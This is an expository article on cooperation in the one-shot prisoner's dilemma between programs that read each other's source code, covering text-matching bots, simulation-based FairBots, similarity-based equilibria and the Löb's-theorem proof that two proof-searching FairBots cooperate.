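# Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma by Reading Source Code, and Whether It Could Evolve

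## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma with readable programs

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player has good reason to act selfishly, but both end up worse off if both do so than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, are usually credited with discovering it in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gains by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports a common view that the game shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

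In the one-shot version the players meet once. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice, and no later round gives either of them a chance to reward or punish. The payoffs used here are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs include everything the player cares about, so a player who dislikes the guilt they would feel about defecting may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

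If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better by one unit either way, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from their own payoffs alone, without knowing anything about the other player's character or intelligence.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same payoffs and adds two weaker arguments for defecting. The first is that defection guarantees at least 1, while cooperation can bring 0. The second is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. Under mutual cooperation, either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting, and a lone cooperator could go from 0 to 1. Under mutual defection, a player who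 switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, so neither switches, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2.

### The argument from similar reasoners

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperation in 1966. He assumed that both players are fully rational, know this about each other, and face exactly the same problem. They will therefore reach the same decision, just as two good students who work the same sum get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so a rational player should cooperate.

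In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called this line of thought superrationality and tested it on twenty friends. He wrote to ask each of them for a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would apply against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If all cooperated, each would get $57; if all defected, $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Even most of the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal.

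Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, gave the standard reply that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." The other players' choices are already fixed, or at least beyond my influence, and defection yields more against any fixed set of choices. The same reasoning applies against an exact replica of me. Even if we are certain to make the same choice, mine does not cause the replica's.

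Hofstadter denied that he needed any such influence. A schoolchild who divides 507 by 13, gets 49, and then corrects it to 39 changes their belief about what other children have written, but not what those children wrote. Similarly, a player who reasons their way to cooperation learns something about where the same reasoning has led everyone else. This is a fair account of how two choices can be linked without causal contact. The two sides dispute whether such a link is a reason to act, and the analogy with division does not settle that. In his review of Robert Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore calls Rapoport's argument the "Symmetry Fallacy".

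The argument also has a more practical weakness. It works only if the other player reasons the same way, and in the ordinary game neither player can check this. Hofstadter picked twenty bright people and told them they were all about equally bright, but fourteen still defected and only six cooperated.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

Howard avoided the dispute by replacing the people with computer programs and dropping the assumption that they are rational. In the program game, each player writes and submits a program without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the other's text and returns one action, cooperate or defect. The two actions determine the payoffs according to the table above.

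Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) traces this possibility to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Every program has to produce an action, so the rules must exclude programs that run forever. Howard uses a time limit, and Tennenholtz uses a language without loops.

Readable code is an extreme assumption, and would be unusual even among artificial agents. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, defend it as a limiting case, because people, firms and governments normally know something about how their counterparts decide, and full access to the code is a simple starting point.

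Treating players as programs also avoids a problem with rules such as "do whatever the other does", which philosophers had already considered for players who can see each other's intentions. If one player adopts that rule and the other adopts "do the opposite of the other", no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both adopt the imitating rule, two pairs of actions satisfy it, and nothing determines which pair the players choose. Programs avoid this problem because each is a definite procedure that either returns an action or fails to return one.

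The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Add CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of its own code, and the payoffs (row program first) are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

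In the last column, the opponent has submitted CliqueBot. A player who answers with CooperateBot earns 0, with DefectBot 1, and with CliqueBot 2. The opponent's program is the same in all three rows, but it cooperates only in the bottom row, because its action depends on the text it receives. The dominance argument compares 3 with 2, and 1 with 0, while holding the other player's *action* fixed. In the program game, a player must instead hold the other player's *program* fixed, and a fixed program can respond differently to different opponents. DefectBot therefore does not dominate, since it earns the same as CliqueBot against the first two opponents and less against the third.

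Nagel's reply does not work here, at least for the person who writes the program. The opponent's program takes the submitted text as input, so the text affects the opponent's action in the ordinary causal sense, and there is no need to appeal to superrationality.

CliqueBot could not collect 3 by defecting against a copy of itself, because a program that defects when it finds a copy has a different text, and the real CliqueBot on the other side would defect against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that transparent agents may do better with irrevocable rules of action than by following whatever intention they form at the moment of choice.

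### Equilibrium and exploitation

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs. Let u₁(p, q) be the first player's payoff when the first player submits p and the second submits q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if u₁(p′, q) ≤ u₁(p, q) for every program p′, and the matching condition holds for the second player.

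Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. If one player switches to any other program, the opposing CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can support any pair of expected payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, with or without randomising, so long as each gets at least 1. Readable code therefore makes cooperation a possible stable outcome, but doesn't by itself make it likely.

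Equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs, while unexploitability is a property of a single program against every possible opponent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a program X as unexploitable if no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. CooperateBot is as exploitable as a program can be, because it cooperates with every program that defects against it. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable, and CliqueBot is also unexploitable. An unexploitable program never receives the payoff of 0, so it gets at least 1 from every opponent, which is as much as DefectBot can guarantee.

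The two notions are equivalent for a program that cooperates with its own copy. To prove this, suppose P cooperates with P, so each player gets 2, and one player then switches to another program Q.

- If P is unexploitable, then either P defects against Q, and Q gets at most 1, or P cooperates with Q and Q cooperates back, and Q gets 2. Switching never pays, so two copies of P are in equilibrium.
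- If P is exploitable, some Q defects while P cooperates. That Q gets 3, and the equilibrium fails.

A designer who wants stable mutual cooperation between copies therefore has to ensure only that the program cooperates with a copy of itself and is unexploitable. The result does not cover how P should treat programs that are different from it but just as willing to cooperate, and CliqueBot does poorly with them.

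Binmore had proposed readable machines before Howard wrote. Howard credits him with the idea of players who carry their Gödel numbers, whole numbers that each encode an entire text or program, on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues quote a passage from Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) in which play begins with an exchange of these numbers. Yet Binmore rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. He wanted a rational player to cope with opponents who think differently and be able to exploit their bad play. That demand alone does not rule out cooperation, since CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot, earning 3, and still cooperates with its copy.

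### Proofs, and programs that refer to themselves

A program could do more with the other program's code than compare texts. It could try to *prove* something about what the other program will do. This requires a formal system, which consists of a precise language, a list of starting statements (axioms), and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it. A program can also search for proofs by checking all possible lists of statements in order of length.

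The most important system here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction (if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it).

PA can be used to reason about programs because texts can be coded as numbers, and the steps of a computation as arithmetical relations between them. As LaVictoire and colleagues note, any program can be represented as a formula of arithmetic. "X cooperates when given the text of Y" is then a statement about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. If X halts and cooperates, one proof lists each step of the run. Sometimes there is a much shorter proof. For example, if a program computes for a million years and then cooperates whatever the result, its last line is enough to show what it will do.

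A program that acts on proofs is only as safe as the proof system it uses. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, including the statement that DefectBot cooperates, so a program that relied on such a system could be led to take any action. The designer relies on a stronger property, soundness, which means that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. Almost all mathematicians accept that PA is sound.

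If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues call this difference essential, and DefectBot shows why. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that *PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates*, because that would amount to proving that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove it. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, a PA proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out.

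To check whether an opponent cooperates with it, a program has to refer to its own complete text. It cannot simply contain a copy of that text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Instead, it can use a technique called quining, named after the logician W. V. Quine. The program has two parts, a set of instructions and a quoted copy of those instructions stored as data. The copy leaves out the data, so it does not have to contain itself. To reconstruct its full text, the program writes out the data twice, first without quotation marks to produce the instructions and then with them to produce the data.

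Howard gives a version in plain English. A reader who follows it checks that a text opens with a certain quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only Howard's own instructions pass. He also prints a working BASIC program, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines that store them as data, and a final line that marks the end. Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem guarantees that, whatever a program is meant to do with its own code, some program does it.

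A program can therefore read its opponent's source code, form a precise statement about how the opponent will act towards it, and search for a proof. One remaining question is which programs can cooperate safely, meaning that they cannot be exploited but still reach mutual cooperation with more than exact copies of themselves. Another is whether mutation and selection could produce such programs and then keep them. Howard thought that a population of self-recognising programs would be secure, because a small group of invaders would do badly and die out, but he doubted that direct recognition of genetic code ever occurs in nature. Whether such programs could become common and whether they would then last need separate answers, because a type that would last once common may have no way to become common.

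## Cooperating by recognising a copy or by simulating the opponent

The simplest program that cooperates safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished paper of 1984, which Howard discovered only as his own paper was about to go to print. Tennenholtz later built his account of program equilibrium around the same program. In pseudocode:

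```
CliqueBot(opponent's text):
    if opponent's text = CliqueBot's text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Two copies are in equilibrium, since a player who switches to any other text gets at most 1 instead of 2.

The case for CliqueBot is that it only has to make one comparison. It doesn't forecast what the opponent will do, so it can't get a forecast wrong, and no impostor can pass its test. Howard imagines a tournament in which five CliqueBots and five DefectBots each play everyone else once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. However, one tournament does not settle whether CliqueBots would hold off mutants over many generations.

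Tennenholtz extends the idea to games with any number of players. For each player i, let vᵢ be the lowest payoff to which the others can hold i when i responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over i's actions) of i's expected payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 1, the payoff of mutual defection. All the players submit the same text, which lists a strategy for each player to follow and, for each player i, the strategies by which the others can hold i to at most vᵢ. If the texts all match, each program plays its own player's strategy. If player i's text differs, the other programs punish i with the strategies listed for that case. Tennenholtz's result for the prisoner's dilemma therefore holds in general, with vᵢ in place of 1. He also proves that program equilibria can reach no other payoffs.

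Many of these equilibria favour one player. Suppose the common text has the row player always cooperate and the column player cooperate with probability 0.6. The row player gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the column player gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The row player has no better option, since the column player would defect against any other text, leaving the row player with at most 1. The equilibrium holds unless the column player's probability of cooperating is below one half, in which case the row player would do better with DefectBot. Two people who want to cooperate by matching texts therefore have to agree on how often each will cooperate, as well as on the text itself.

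### The weakness of exact matching

Suppose someone copies CliqueBot but adds one extra space, and changes the stored copy of the text to match. Each version still cooperates with its own copies. But when the two versions meet, each reads a text that differs from its own, so both defect. They get 1 each instead of 2 because of a space that is irrelevant to the game.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written much of the later work on this problem, gives another example. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These two programs also defect against each other, because their texts differ. Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write complicated programs separately,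 perhaps years apart, are very unlikely to produce the same one.

Howard saw the problem and suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. He also noted that a programmer could write two different programs that recognise each other, although neither recognises its own copy. Both ideas let more pairs of programs cooperate, but some piece of text still has to match exactly.

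Looser textual tests are easier to pass and also easier to cheat, because a program can contain the text a test looks for and still defect. In the interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament of such programs, around 2014, in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Running the opponent

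A program could run the opponent's code to see what it does. The obvious design runs the opponent on the program's own text and plays the same action. This works well against an opponent that does not simulate. Such an opponent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so its designer has a good reason to make it cooperate.

Two copies of this design never reach a decision, because each run waits for another to finish. To choose an action, program A has to run program B on A's text. That run of B has to run A on B's text, which has to run B again, and so on.

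A time limit stops the regress but doesn't produce cooperation. Howard considers a program that simulates its opponent for up to N steps, copies its move if the simulation finishes, and otherwise defects. When this program plays its copy, the simulation can't finish. If the copy took N steps or fewer, the program would have to simulate all of them and then take at least one more step to act, so it would run longer than its copy, which is impossible because the two are identical. Both programs therefore run out of time and defect. A program with a much larger N can forecast one with a smaller N, which gives a hierarchy of forecasters with no program at the top.

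Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress with a small amount of chance. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, uses a fixed probability ε (epsilon) greater than zero:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent's text):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on this program's text
        do whatever that run does
```

When two copies meet, each run ends at once with probability ε and starts one further run with probability 1 − ε. At least k nested runs occur with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the process ends with probability 1. The expected number of nested runs is

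(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε,

or 1/ε if the outermost run counts too. With ε = 0.01, a program needs 100 runs on average.

The innermost run cooperates because it stopped without simulating anything. Each run above it copies the action of the run below, so two copies cooperate with certainty, even though the number of nested simulations is random. Their values of ε can differ, and one of them can even be zero.

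Oesterheld's program closely resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each enclosing run to a later one. Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games and converts strategies for the repeated game into programs for the one-shot game, provided they respond only to the opponent's last move. Each resulting program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy it came from.

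### When cheating a simulator pays

Against DefectBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. It gets (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 = 1 − ε, while DefectBot gets (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 3 = 1 + 2ε, so the program is slightly exploitable. Among programs that never randomise, any exploitability prevents two copies from being in equilibrium. Copies of Oesterheld's program can still be in equilibrium because DefectBot gets 3 only with probability ε.

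To find out when deviation fails to pay, consider an arbitrary opponent and let p be the probability that it cooperates when it runs on the text of Oesterheld's program. The opponent receives the same text whether it is playing for real or inside a simulation, so it cannot cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

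The standard payoffs split neatly into two parts. A player gets 1 from their own defection and 2 from the other player's cooperation, which gives 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for mutual cooperation. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

(1 − p) + 2q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 when the opponent always cooperates. If ε is exactly 1/2, every p yields 2. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does best by always defecting. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 1/2. The upper limit depends on the payoffs. With 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 2/3, as Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

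| ε | Expected nested runs | Program's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

A smaller ε gives better protection but takes more computation. Filan objects that the programs spend most of their running time repeatedly simulating each other. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could detect the pattern. It could then draw the simulation depth at random without making the calls, or deduce that copying cooperation at every level must end in cooperation.

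Unlike CliqueBot, the program treats opponents that act alike the same way, however differently they are written, so spacing and word order don't matter. It can also run an opponent that nobody understands, such as a large neural network. Oesterheld shows in the same note that it cooperates with several programs that search for proofs. It does not cooperate with CliqueBot, which defects against everything except its copy.

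Oesterheld's program also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Filan finds this sad, but Oesterheld is less sure. He imagines an opponent who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if it meets the first program, but the second will defect against it. This argument depends on the assumption that someone wrote CooperateBot for a strategic purpose. Filan points out that most things in the world are not players at all, and nobody needs to cooperate with a water bottle. Oesterheld agrees that a program that exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates robustly with its copy would be desirable.

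### Which outcomes simulation can reach

Text matching can support every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, ask whether simulation can too. Oesterheld's original program cannot support all of these payoffs, even in two-player games, and it can fail to halt with three players.

Suppose each of three programs stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, and the tree of runs may grow forever. The probability h that the tree ends satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because a run ends either immediately or when both of its simulations end. The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε = 0.1, so the program never acts in eight out of nine cases.

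Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the program fix its depth before it simulates anything. It reads a list of random numbers until one falls below ε, and its depth, T, is how many numbers came before that one. If T is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on the same list with some of the first numbers removed, which puts them at smaller depths. No chain of simulations can be longer than T, so the programs halt. They can also examine several opponents and a whole history of simulated moves. The same simulations recur, so a program has to store its results. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, although the program still halts with probability 1.

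If all the programs can read the same random list, this design can support any payoffs that the players could produce together, even by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player i gets strictly more than vᵢ. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) reach a similar result for agents who watch a simulation of their own game together, with further simulations nested inside it. They prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely.

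Simulation is not always enough without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing, but at most two pirates can do this, and lower-numbered pirates go first. Any pirate can instead hire a lawyer. If two do so, the lawyer enforces an even split that leaves everyone with 9 after the fee, but if only one does, the lawyer cannot stop a defector.

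The first pirate now submits a program that defects three-quarters of the time. The other two simulate it using separate random numbers, so each sees a defection three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of the first pirate's actual move. If they respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both hire one only 9 times in 16, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Both figures are above 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to simulation-based programs in general, provided that programs may not punish others by refusing to halt.

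Some outcomes depend on how many times a program looks. In one of their examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it. The second player receives double the amount sent, $6, and can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the second player is greedy with probability g, and the first player simulates once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair. The second player then expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which is 2 when g is zero but 2.25 when g is one quarter, so a little greed pays. If the first player runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the second player expects

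(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which never exceeds 2. Cooper and colleagues' general-purpose design cannot support this fair outcome without shared randomness, but this simpler program can. Exactly which outcomes simulation can reach remains an open question.

These difficulties don't arise in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooper and colleagues prove that separate randomness is enough if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. The standard payoffs have this form, since a player gets 1 for defecting and 2 if the other player cooperates. Simulators can therefore support any payoffs that the two players could produce by acting independently, including lopsided ones, as long as both get more than 1. Tennenholtz's range is the same except that it also includes payoffs of exactly 1.

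### Seeing only how similar the players are

Both approaches assume that each program has all of the other's code, which is rare in practice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) replaces the code with a single number that measures how different the two players' policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might see that their policies came from the same code base.

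In the simplest version, each player submits a threshold, θ₁ or θ₂. Each then observes a noisy difference, |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player. A player cooperates if the difference they observe is no greater than their threshold. If both choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

Suppose the first player lowers their threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 1/2. The two policies are now d apart. The first player cooperates only if d + Z ≤ 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d, and the second player cooperates only if d + Z ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − d. The first player gains 2d from defecting more often and loses 2 × d because the second player cooperates less often. With the standard payoffs these effects cancel, so the change leaves the first player's expected payoff the same. If cooperation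 were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, the first player would have a net loss of d, and the equilibrium would be strict.

The standard payoffs are thus a borderline case, and the outcome depends a good deal on the shape of the noise. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with the standard payoffs, if the noise has a single peak, as in a bell curve, the players must choose equal thresholds no higher than the peak. With symmetric bell-shaped noise, each player then cooperates at most half the time. When the noise is evenly spread, there are also equilibria with no cooperation, since two players with thresholds of zero or below always defect.

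Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem: any outcome that gives each player i at least vᵢ is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 when the opponent submits exactly the prescribed policy and 1 otherwise, which amounts to CliqueBot's test. More natural measures allow fewer outcomes. If the measure meets a few conditions, such as that no policy counts as more similar to a given policy than a copy of it does, then the best equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is unique, and both players cooperate with the same probability. This rules out the unequal outcomes that full access to the code allows.

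They also tested whether neural networks could learn such equilibria in games with a richer set of actions. The networks took turns adjusting to each other, and those that started from random settings generally ended in mutual defection. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria when they then trained against each other.

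## How FairBot cooperates by proof

Text matching rejects almost every willing partner, and simulation needs some randomness to keep it from running forever. Searching for proofs can avoid both problems, because a proof can establish what a program will do without running it, and whether the proof exists doesn't depend on the opponent's spacing or word order.

Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, brought this idea to the online forum LessWrong in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). In the easier of his two puzzles, a program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 if it doesn't. In the harder puzzle, two programs each search for a proof that they both return the same value, and each returns 1 (for cooperation) if it finds such a proof. Slepnev had studied the logic for only four days and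 warned that his argument might be wrong, but he thought the first program would return 1 and the other two would cooperate. Several early readers expected the first program to return 0.

Barasz and colleagues, who credit Slepnev with the proof, built their paper on a simpler rule. Barasz and colleagues call the program FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
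        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

FairBot gets its own source code by quining, then looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. PA has infinitely many proofs, so a real program that never found the right one would search forever. Barasz and colleagues therefore use an idealised FairBot that cooperates if such a proof exists, however long, and otherwise defects. DupocBot only checks proofs up to a fixed length, so it always stops.

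FairBot is unexploitable. It cooperates with an opponent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, any X that FairBot cooperates with also cooperates, so FairBot never gets 0. If X always halts, the weaker assumption that PA is consistent is enough. A defecting X would have a finite run, so PA could prove that X defects, which would contradict the proof that X cooperates.

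### FairBot against itself

FairBot's move against its own copy is much harder to work out, because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. If PA has a proof that they cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates. If PA has no such proof, both searches fail and both defect.

A proof that one copy of FairBot cooperates with another would seem to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that no proof of limited length could contain this regress, so one might expect both copies to defect.

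PA proves that both cooperate. The mathematician Lionel Levine calls this result "deeply surprising" in *Math for AI safety* (2026). The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 and the fact that each program cooperates if a suitable proof exists, without following either program through its search.

### The box and its three rules

For any statement A, logicians write □A for "PA proves A". Proofs can be coded as numbers, so □A is itself a statement of arithmetic, namely that some number codes a PA proof of A. Levine distinguishes this statement from the remark, made from outside PA, that PA proves A. □A can appear as a line in a PA proof. The symbol → means "if … then", ↔ means "if and only if", and ∧ means "and".

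Löb's argument needs three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. Checking a proof takes only arithmetic, which PA can do.
- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone with a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can join them and add B as a last line.
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □A → □□A. PA can itself carry out the reasoning behind necessitation.

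The list leaves out □A → A, the principle that if PA proves A, then A is true. Löb showed that PA proves this only for statements A that PA already proves, even though anyone who accepts that PA is sound accepts it for every A.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a statement equivalent to its own *un*provability, and Henkin asked whether a statement equivalent to its own provability is provable. "FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself" is such a statement, because FairBot cooperates with its copy if and only if PA proves that it does.

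### Löb's theorem

The theorem is: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The proof uses a helper statement, S, which reads "if PA proves this statement, then A". Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that PA has such a statement, much as quining gives a program access to its own text. PA proves each line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | Construction of S |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → A)) | Necessitation, from the left-to-right half of line 1 |
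| 3 | □S → □(□S → A) | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Distribution again |
| 5 | □S → □□S | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □S → □A | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □A → A | The theorem's assumption |
| 8 | □S → A | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 10 | □S | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | A | Lines 8 and 10 |

Suppose PA proves S. Then PA also proves that it proves S. Together these yield A, so PA proves A. By assumption, if PA proves A, then A is true. So if PA proves S, A is true. This conditional is S itself, so PA has proved S, and A follows.

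This argument proves A only if line 7 is available, which is not the case for every A. If S referred to truth instead of provability, the argument would prove anything, since "if this statement is true, then A" leads to A whatever A is. Lines 1 to 6, however, require no knowledge of what A is about. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, make the same point about cooperation. The corresponding part of their proof uses nothing about the agents except their ability to find proofs of a certain length.

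In the version that Slepnev wrote up in full, a program looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0. His argument shows that it returns 1. A reader of his post asked why a second helper statement, with 2 in place of 1, doesn't show that it returns 2. Line 7 holds for 1 because the code guarantees that the program returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does. The same line fails for 2 because the program might find a proof that it returns 1 first, and then it would return 1 even if there were also a proof for 2.

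### The Löbian circle

Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself. The code guarantees □A → A, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A, so both copies cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues regard it as an accident that the two programs are the same here, and they give a second proof that doesn't depend on it. Take two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and let B be the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B. PA can confirm both facts from the two texts, and the rest follows:

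| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B and □B → A | The two programs' rules |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from line 4 |

Barasz and colleagues call line 1 a Löbian circle. Each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, which seemed to lead to a regress. Löb's theorem turns the circle into a finite proof. The helper statement here is "if PA proves this statement, then both programs cooperate".

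Each FairBot gets 2, and since both are unexploitable, the pair is a program equilibrium. Unlike two CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate without having any text in common. Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of reasoning for programs with limited proof length in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### Why the same argument does not prove defection

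FairBot cooperates if a proof exists that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. This rule seems to treat the two actions evenly, so why doesn't Löb's theorem also prove that two FairBots defect?

Let D be the statement that both defect. The theorem applies to D only if PA proves □D → D. Suppose PA proves D. FairBot₁ defects only if PA has *no* proof that FairBot₂ cooperates. The proof of D shows that FairBot₂ defects, but this rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, both proofs would exist, and FairBot₁ would find the proof that FairBot₂ cooperates and so cooperate too. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so this argument does not prove □D → D in PA.

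The same obstacle applies against every opponent. FairBot defects only when PA has no proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA would have to prove its own consistency to prove that no such proof exists. PA therefore never proves that FairBot defects, even against DefectBot, although PA+1 easily proves it in that case.

LaVictoire described the asymmetry similarly when announcing the paper on LessWrong in 2013. A short proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but nothing similar holds for defection, because PA cannot rule out that it will later prove a contradiction.

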